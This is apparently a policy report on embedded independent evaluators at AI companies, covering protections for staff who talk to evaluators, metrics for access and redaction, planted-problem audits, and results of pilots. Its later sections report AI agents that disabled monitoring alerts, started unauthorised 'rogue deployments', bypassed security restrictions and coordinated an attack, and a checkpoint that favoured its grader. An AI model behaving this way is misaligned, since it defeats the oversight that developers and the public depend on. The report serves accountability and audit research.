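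Balesni says in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers, in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

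OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also repeated its commitment to outside assessors, and it signed agreements with four of them the following month.

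Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Balesni's care in removing sensitive details suggests good faith, but he and OpenAI could honestly disagree about which details were sensitive. OpenAI may have stronger evidence and prefer not to publish it, since companies usually keep personnel matters private. But its refusal to explain what the researchers did also prevents other employees from learning what they must avoid.

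That uncertainty could discourage staff from speaking to evaluators, whether or not the dismissals were fair. Wang wrote that people still at OpenAI would conclude that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". CNBC reports that Balesni wrote in a post that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured how many employees now avoid evaluators. But watching three colleagues lose their jobs probably had some effect.

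The terms OpenAI announced in November are unlikely to reassure nervous employees. According to Boise State Public Radio, if Apollo is contacted by someone OpenAI has not pre-approved, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps Apollo reach experts it already knows about, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to raise a concern without her manager finding out.

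### A clause protecting conversations with evaluators

Companies do need to act against real leaks. An employee who sends model weights to a friend shouldn't escape punishment by also mentioning a safety concern to METR. The clause below separates conversations with evaluators from disclosures to anyone else:

> 1. Any employee may discuss a safety concern with the Evaluator's approved staff, in private and without telling a manager. The employee may share confidential information that the Evaluator reasonably needs to understand the concern.
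> 2. This clause does not allow employees to share model weights, passwords, customers' personal data or the Company's legal advice.
> 3. The Company will not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for a conversation this clause allows, or for refusing to describe one. It will not search devices or messages to find out who spoke to the Evaluator.
> 4. The Company may investigate if it has specific evidence that an employee shared material listed in paragraph 2, or gave confidential information to someone outside the Evaluator's approved staff without permission. It may suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems, on full pay, during the investigation.
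> 5. Before punishing the employee, the Company will state in writing what the employee shared, with whom, when, and which rule this broke. The employee will have five working days to reply. If the employee disputes the charge, a neutral expert will read the evidence in confidence and decide whether the employee broke the rule.
> 6. The Company will not dismiss an employee for a first, honest mistake about what paragraph 1 allows.
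> 7. If the Evaluator receives material listed in paragraph 2, it will secure it and, within 24 hours, tell the Company what it received. It will not identify the source unless the law requires it to.
> 8. The Company will give every employee a copy of this clause, and employees may enforce it themselves. Nothing in this contract prevents an employee or the Evaluator from reporting to a public authority or warning an injured party.

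Paragraph 5 would have helped in October whichever side was right. The researchers would have known exactly what OpenAI accused them of, and OpenAI could have proved its case to the expert without publishing confidential evidence. Other employees could then have trusted the result more.

A company might object that paragraph 1 lets thousands of employees discuss secrets with outsiders, but it has already screened those outsiders and made them sign confidentiality agreements. If it doesn't trust them to hear a researcher explain a safety problem, it probably shouldn't have embedded them. It could reasonably ask for a short exception covering, say, a few highly secret projects, provided that employees can raise concerns about those projects with at least one named evaluator.

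Paragraph 8 lets employees enforce the clause themselves because they are not parties to the main contract, which is between the company and the evaluator. Without paragraph 8, a dismissed researcher might have to rely on the evaluator to sue, and the evaluator may be reluctant if it wants the company to invite it back.

The company may still claim that it dismissed somebody for poor work. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The neutral expert could apply the same test to anyone who loses a job within a year of speaking to the evaluator.

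Even a strong clause won't protect an employee whose manager sees her enter the evaluator's office the day before a damaging notice arrives and guesses that she was the source. The evaluator can make such guesses harder by scheduling a private half-hour meeting with every member of a team, including those with nothing to report.

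## How to tell whether an arrangement works

An embedded evaluation can fail in three ways. The evaluator may miss a serious problem, find one but be unable to report it, or report it and have the company do nothing. Each failure needs its own test, because an evaluator that can publish without redactions may still miss problems, and the company may still ignore the ones it reports.

A published report doesn't settle any of these questions, because readers see only the problems that the evaluator found and was able to publish, and can't tell how many it missed or had to leave out. A friendly statement from the company is even weaker evidence. After METR and Redwood summarised their review of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI said the findings "helped strengthen safeguards", CNA reports. This may well be true, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, and OpenAI would have had the same reason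 to say it if it had fixed only the easiest flaws.

### Five things to count

One measure of how quickly a company admits evaluators is the number of days from the event that triggers a visit until the evaluator can start work. A company could improve this figure by issuing badges on day two but withholding important records until day 30, so the date the records arrive matters too. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators were on site eight days after OpenAI's announcement but waited 25 days for a nearly complete set of transcripts. The number of working days an evaluator gets also matters. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and received four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

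The share of requests that the company refuses is easy to calculate, but either side can easily distort it. The company can approve 50 requests for ordinary documents and refuse the only essential one, or avoid refusing anything by never replying. The evaluator can lower the share by not asking for things it expects the company to refuse. An unanswered request should therefore count as a refusal once the deadline passes, and the evaluator should mark its essential requests before sending them.

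Refusals should also affect the evaluator's conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), the founding paper of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For example, if a company won't show that it monitors a group of servers, the evaluator could assume that it doesn't. Financial auditors respond more mildly when they can't get enough evidence, by qualifying their opinion or declining to give one.

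The most useful measure of redaction is the share of conclusions whose evidence the company removed. Counting words or passages would be misleading, because one missing number can matter more than ten missing pages. The share needs a careful definition, since a strict count would include the reasoning extracts missing from METR's GPT-5 evaluation, although Sato did not think they mattered to the conclusions. An evaluator could also lower the share by splitting one harmless conclusion into five, or by dropping a conclusion that the company was likely to redact. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on a list of questions at the start and counting any question without a published answer as redacted.

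Counting the days from draft to release can mislead because much of the negotiation may happen before anything is called a draft. METR sent the companies a courtesy draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* only a week before the planned publication date, but each company had already gone through a private report and approved the non-public information that METR could use. A scorecard should therefore also count from the evaluator's last day of access, a date that is harder to dispute. By that count, METR and Redwood's summary of their monitoring review took 72 days.

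The last measure is the share of recommendations that the company has carried out and an outsider has rechecked. Companies can raise it with narrow patches that stop the evaluator's exact attack but not slight variations, so the recheck should include new variants. Evaluators can raise it by recommending easy changes. The scorecard should separate serious recommendations from minor ones and show the company's claims beside the confirmed fixes. OpenAI's summer pilot had no confirmed fixes at publication.

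### An invented scorecard

The figures below describe an invented company that hosted the same evaluator three times in one year: before a release, during a training run and after an incident.

| Measure | Before release | Training run | Incident | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from trigger to first access | 2 | 5 | 9 | Median 5 |
| Days from trigger to complete records | 6 | 12 | 41 | Median 12 |
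| Requests refused or unanswered | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Conclusions with redacted evidence | 0 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Days from draft to release | 18 | 21 | 64 | Median 21 |
| Recommendations the company says it has fixed | 8 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Recommendations fixed and independently confirmed | 5 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 9 of 25 (36%) |

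If the company published only the final column, it could truthfully say that it had granted four in five requests and fixed 80 percent of the problems. But in the column for the incident, half the requests failed, the records took almost six weeks to arrive, and nobody has confirmed a single fix. This arrangement works when little is at stake but fails when the company is in trouble. Scorecards should therefore give results for each engagement rather than one combined grade, in which two easy visits could hide a bad one.

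Suppose also that eight of the 20 conclusions were unfavourable to the company, and that all four redactions removed evidence for those eight. If the company had picked four conclusions at random, the chance of this would have been only about 1.4 percent. The pattern could still be innocent, because a description of a security hole is both unfavourable and dangerous to publish. Readers would need the redaction log to judge whether security explains it.

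### Planting known problems

None of these counts can reveal a problem that the evaluator missed, because nobody knows it is there. To measure how often the evaluator misses problems, somebody has to know in advance what there is to find. A neutral party, such as a government testing institute, could insert fake evidence of misbehaviour into a copy of the company's records, seal a list of what it inserted, and compare the list with the evaluator's findings.

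American airport security shows why this is worth doing. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners find weapons every day, but nobody could have worked out from those finds how much they were missing.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model through an API, failed. Four teams and one model are too few to establish a general rule, but the result supports evaluators who say they need deep access.

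In an embedded version, the neutral party should plant problems in copies rather than live systems, where a fake alert could send engineers chasing an attack that never happened. It should include plenty of clean records, or an evaluator could get a perfect score by flagging everything. As few of the company's employees as possible should know about the test, because one of them could tip off the evaluator to make the arrangement look good. Afterwards, the company should delete the fake transcripts so they don't end up in a future model's training data.

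Planted problems will probably be easier to find than real ones, since people invent faults they can imagine. A good result also wouldn't show that the evaluator would report a real fault that could delay a major release, because nobody at the company will be angry at the evaluator for reporting one that an outsider planted.

### What small numbers can and can't establish

Suppose an evaluator finds seven of ten planted problems. The best single estimate of its detection rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could be very different. An evaluator that normally finds 35 percent of problems would find seven or more out of ten about one time in 40, and one that normally finds 93 percent would find seven or fewer about as often. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 35 to 93 percent, which covers both a poor evaluator and an excellent one. If the evaluator had found 70 of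 100, the interval would be about 60 to 79 percent.

These intervals hold only if each planted problem is a separate test. If all ten are variations on the same trick, an evaluator that knows the trick will find them all, so the effective sample size is closer to one.

A run of clean reports is also less reassuring than it sounds. If a neutral expert examines 20 reports and finds no improper redaction in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. At that rate, each report has an 86 percent chance of being clean, and the chance that all 20 are clean is:

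0.86²⁰ ≈ 5 percent

Bringing the upper limit down to 5 percent would take about 60 clean reports in a row. Companies have so far agreed to roughly ten embedded engagements, so nobody will have that many comparable reports for years.

Small tests are more useful for exposing very bad arrangements. An evaluator that finds none of ten planted problems almost certainly has a true detection rate below about 31 percent, which is enough to act on without running another 90 tests. Companies and evaluators should therefore use these tests to catch serious failures, not to rank one evaluator slightly above another.

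### A second evaluator on the same records

A second team can estimate how much the first one missed without planting anything, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the first team finds 12 problems in a set of records, the second finds ten, and six problems are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, so it seems to find about 60 percent of what is there. Its 12 problems are then about 60 percent of the total:

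12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

The two teams found 16 different problems between them, so about four probably remain.

This estimate is likely to be too low. It assumes that the two teams find problems independently, but some problems are easier for everyone to find, and evaluators often share methods and former colleagues. Two teams that miss the same kinds of problems would produce nearly identical lists and wrongly conclude that almost nothing was left. The second team should therefore come from a different background. For example, a security firm might be a better check on METR than another alignment nonprofit.

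The second team must also work without seeing the first team's list. As with the repeat checks in Gujarat, an evaluator might be more careful if it knew that someone would reread a random sample of its transcripts. But the check covers only the records both teams receive. If the company's search left out hundreds of transcripts, as OpenAI's did at first in the Hugging Face investigation, both teams would miss them.

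### California's suit as a later check

Courts, regulators and leaks can eventually reveal facts that an evaluator should have found. California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026 alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, may do this. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California claims that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

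The figure is an allegation about what OpenAI said in private, and no court has made a finding on it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging* (2026) points out that the incidents are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A "loss of control" could mean anything from an attack on another company to an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid. The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, so the state may not know how serious most of them were.

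OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and a rival that reviewed none of its own might report no incidents and still be less safe.

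If a dated list of the incidents comes out in court, outsiders could compare it with the evaluators' work. Each incident would belong in one of these groups:

- The incident was outside the evaluator's agreed scope or dates.
- It was within scope, but the company didn't provide the records.
- The evaluator had the records and missed the incident.
- The evaluator found it but couldn't publish it.
- The evaluator published it.

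Only incidents in the third group count against the evaluator's skill. A large first group would suggest that the company drew the scope badly or to suit itself. For instance, the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If the court agrees, people could ask whether those signs appeared before 26 June, the first day METR and Redwood's investigation covered.

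The case may never produce such a list. OpenAI could settle without admitting anything, and a judge could seal the sensitive records. Even a full trial would probably come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust a report published this winter. The facts that emerge later are also a biased sample. Courts and journalists concentrate on incidents that hurt somebody or look dramatic, so an evaluator that missed 20 quiet failures might never appear in the news.

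OpenAI has already used outside reports in its own defence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson listed publishing "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps the company had taken since the attack. Publishing them was worthwhile and is evidence that OpenAI let evaluators speak, but it doesn't show that the company fixed what they found. The article also reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An evaluator could test directly whether agents can still do this.

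### Meta's 2020 election research

Outsiders have studied a sensitive question inside a large technology company before, with an independent observer watching. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) invited academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans during that year's presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its other members.

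The academics had good terms. Meta covered the costs of the research but didn't pay the academics. They had the final say over the text of their papers, and Meta could object only to protect privacy or meet its legal obligations. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder for anyone to hide an unwelcome result. But Meta's employees handled the raw data and ran the analyses, because the company didn't want outsiders to see users' private information.

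In *Independence by Permission* (2023), the observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't consider the project a model for future work between companies and academics. Meta had shaped how the work proceeded, and its employees knew far more than the academics about what data existed. The academics couldn't request data they didn't know about, so even a low share of refused requests wouldn't have ruled out this problem.

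A dispute over one of the experiments shows how this kind of ignorance can affect readers. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some consenting users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of their usual feed. They saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Readers could easily conclude from this that Facebook's usual algorithm protected people from misinformation.

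Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged that interpretation in a letter to *Science*. They pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency changes to its feed around the election, in the middle of the experiment, and found that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by at least 24 percent afterward. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was, for part of the experiment, unusually good at filtering misinformation. They replied that they had already warned in their paper that a different algorithm could have produced different results.

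Both sides have a reasonable case. The paper included the warning, and the letter doesn't show that anybody falsified data or that the finding about attitudes was wrong. But a general warning that algorithms can change is much less useful than a statement of when this one changed and in which direction.

The same thing could easily happen in an AI evaluation, because companies often change their systems while evaluators are studying them. CNA reports that METR and Redwood dealt with this at OpenAI by assessing the monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July. A company should also give its evaluator a dated list of every relevant change during the engagement, and the evaluator should publish the changes that could affect its conclusions. It would also help to have an observer like Wagner, who could attend meetings and describe the relationship without having to produce the findings,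 and so had less reason than the researchers to play down its problems.

### AVERI's assurance levels

Two evaluators may both report finding no serious problem, even though one spent three weeks prompting a model and the other spent two years reading everything the company had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence such a conclusion deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

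| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a model, raw chains of thought, a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safety documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
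| 2: moderate | Months at least; samples of logs and training data, past incidents, decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppy safety practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems in records nobody sampled; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision or system | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
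| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting companies' secrets. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

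Most current engagements would fall in the first two levels. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fit level 1, although its access to internal safety documents and old transcripts goes a little beyond it. Apollo Research has four months and some of the training records that level 2 requires, but level 2 also covers the company's wider practices, which Apollo's narrow assignment leaves out. METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest to level 2. No announced engagement reaches level 3, which also requires someone other than the company to pay the evaluator. That requirement alone would rule out Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic.

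The levels are useful mainly because they discourage readers from treating a brief test as a full inspection. But they describe how much access an evaluator had, not how well it used that access. A careless team with level 2 access could miss problems that a skilled one would find at level 1, so a level should appear alongside the results of planted tests. The paper credits 48 people as authors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, whose own work the scale would grade, and it warns that being listed doesn't imply agreement with everything in it.

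The cost estimates may be too low. The computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about as much as a whole level 1 engagement, excluding salaries. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that automation might reduce costs but that companies and auditors may spend the savings on more computing power.

They also propose that every conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and its safety settings, and lapse when those conditions change. A reader of METR and Redwood's October summary would then have known at once that it described an older monitoring system. The difficulty is deciding which changes matter. If every small update cancelled a conclusion, AI evaluations would usually be out of date before they were published.

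### Results published so far

The *Frontier Risk Report* has the broadest conclusion of any pilot. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

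The report is good evidence that four rival companies will let an outsider publish an uncomfortable conclusion about them as a group. It's much less useful for judging any one company, because METR tried not to invite comparisons. The Hugging Face attack four months later was consistent with METR's general warning, since hundreds of agents coordinated on something nobody had asked them to do. But OpenAI had started those agents itself for a test, so the attack doesn't fully confirm a prediction about agents running without permission.

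METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring is the clearest evidence that embedded evaluators can find flaws the company had missed. Besides the exploit for hiding agents' actions, the reviewers identified a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, according to CNA. Nobody knows how many flaws they missed, and readers of the public summary can't check the reviewers' reasoning.

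The Hugging Face report is stronger on this point than METR's heavily redacted November report on AI research at Anthropic, because the Hugging Face investigators estimated how much of the agents' activity they had been able to read. The METR report shows that Anthropic will let METR publish a conclusion and complain about redactions, which is an achievement, but it is hard to use as evidence about the pace of research.

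AVERI has published a pilot with Google, but it tested an evaluation method rather than an arrangement for embedding evaluators. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how AVERI ran confidential test questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. This solves a common problem in testing, where a company that sees the questions can train its model to answer them.

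Google received a confidential report, but the public got no safety score, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the pilot about whether Gemini is safe. The pilot also fell short of its design, because AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's services to confirm that the enclave was genuine. The computing overhead was under 5 percent, while legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. If others can repeat the method on larger models, a neutral party could use it to run tests that neither the company nor the embedded evaluator has seen.

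Earlier work by Apollo Research gives some idea of what its current pilot might find. MINT Research reports that Apollo tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader over the developers' preferences 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier one. The change supports Apollo's case for testing checkpoints, but it comes from a single scenario and an experimental run without safety training, so the figures don't show how often a released model would behave this way.

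OpenAI said in November that reports from its four new assessors were still to come, according to ITPro. Transluce's report may be the most useful for judging the arrangement, because its promised account of requests and refusals should let outsiders calculate what share of requests OpenAI refused and decide whether the refusals mattered.
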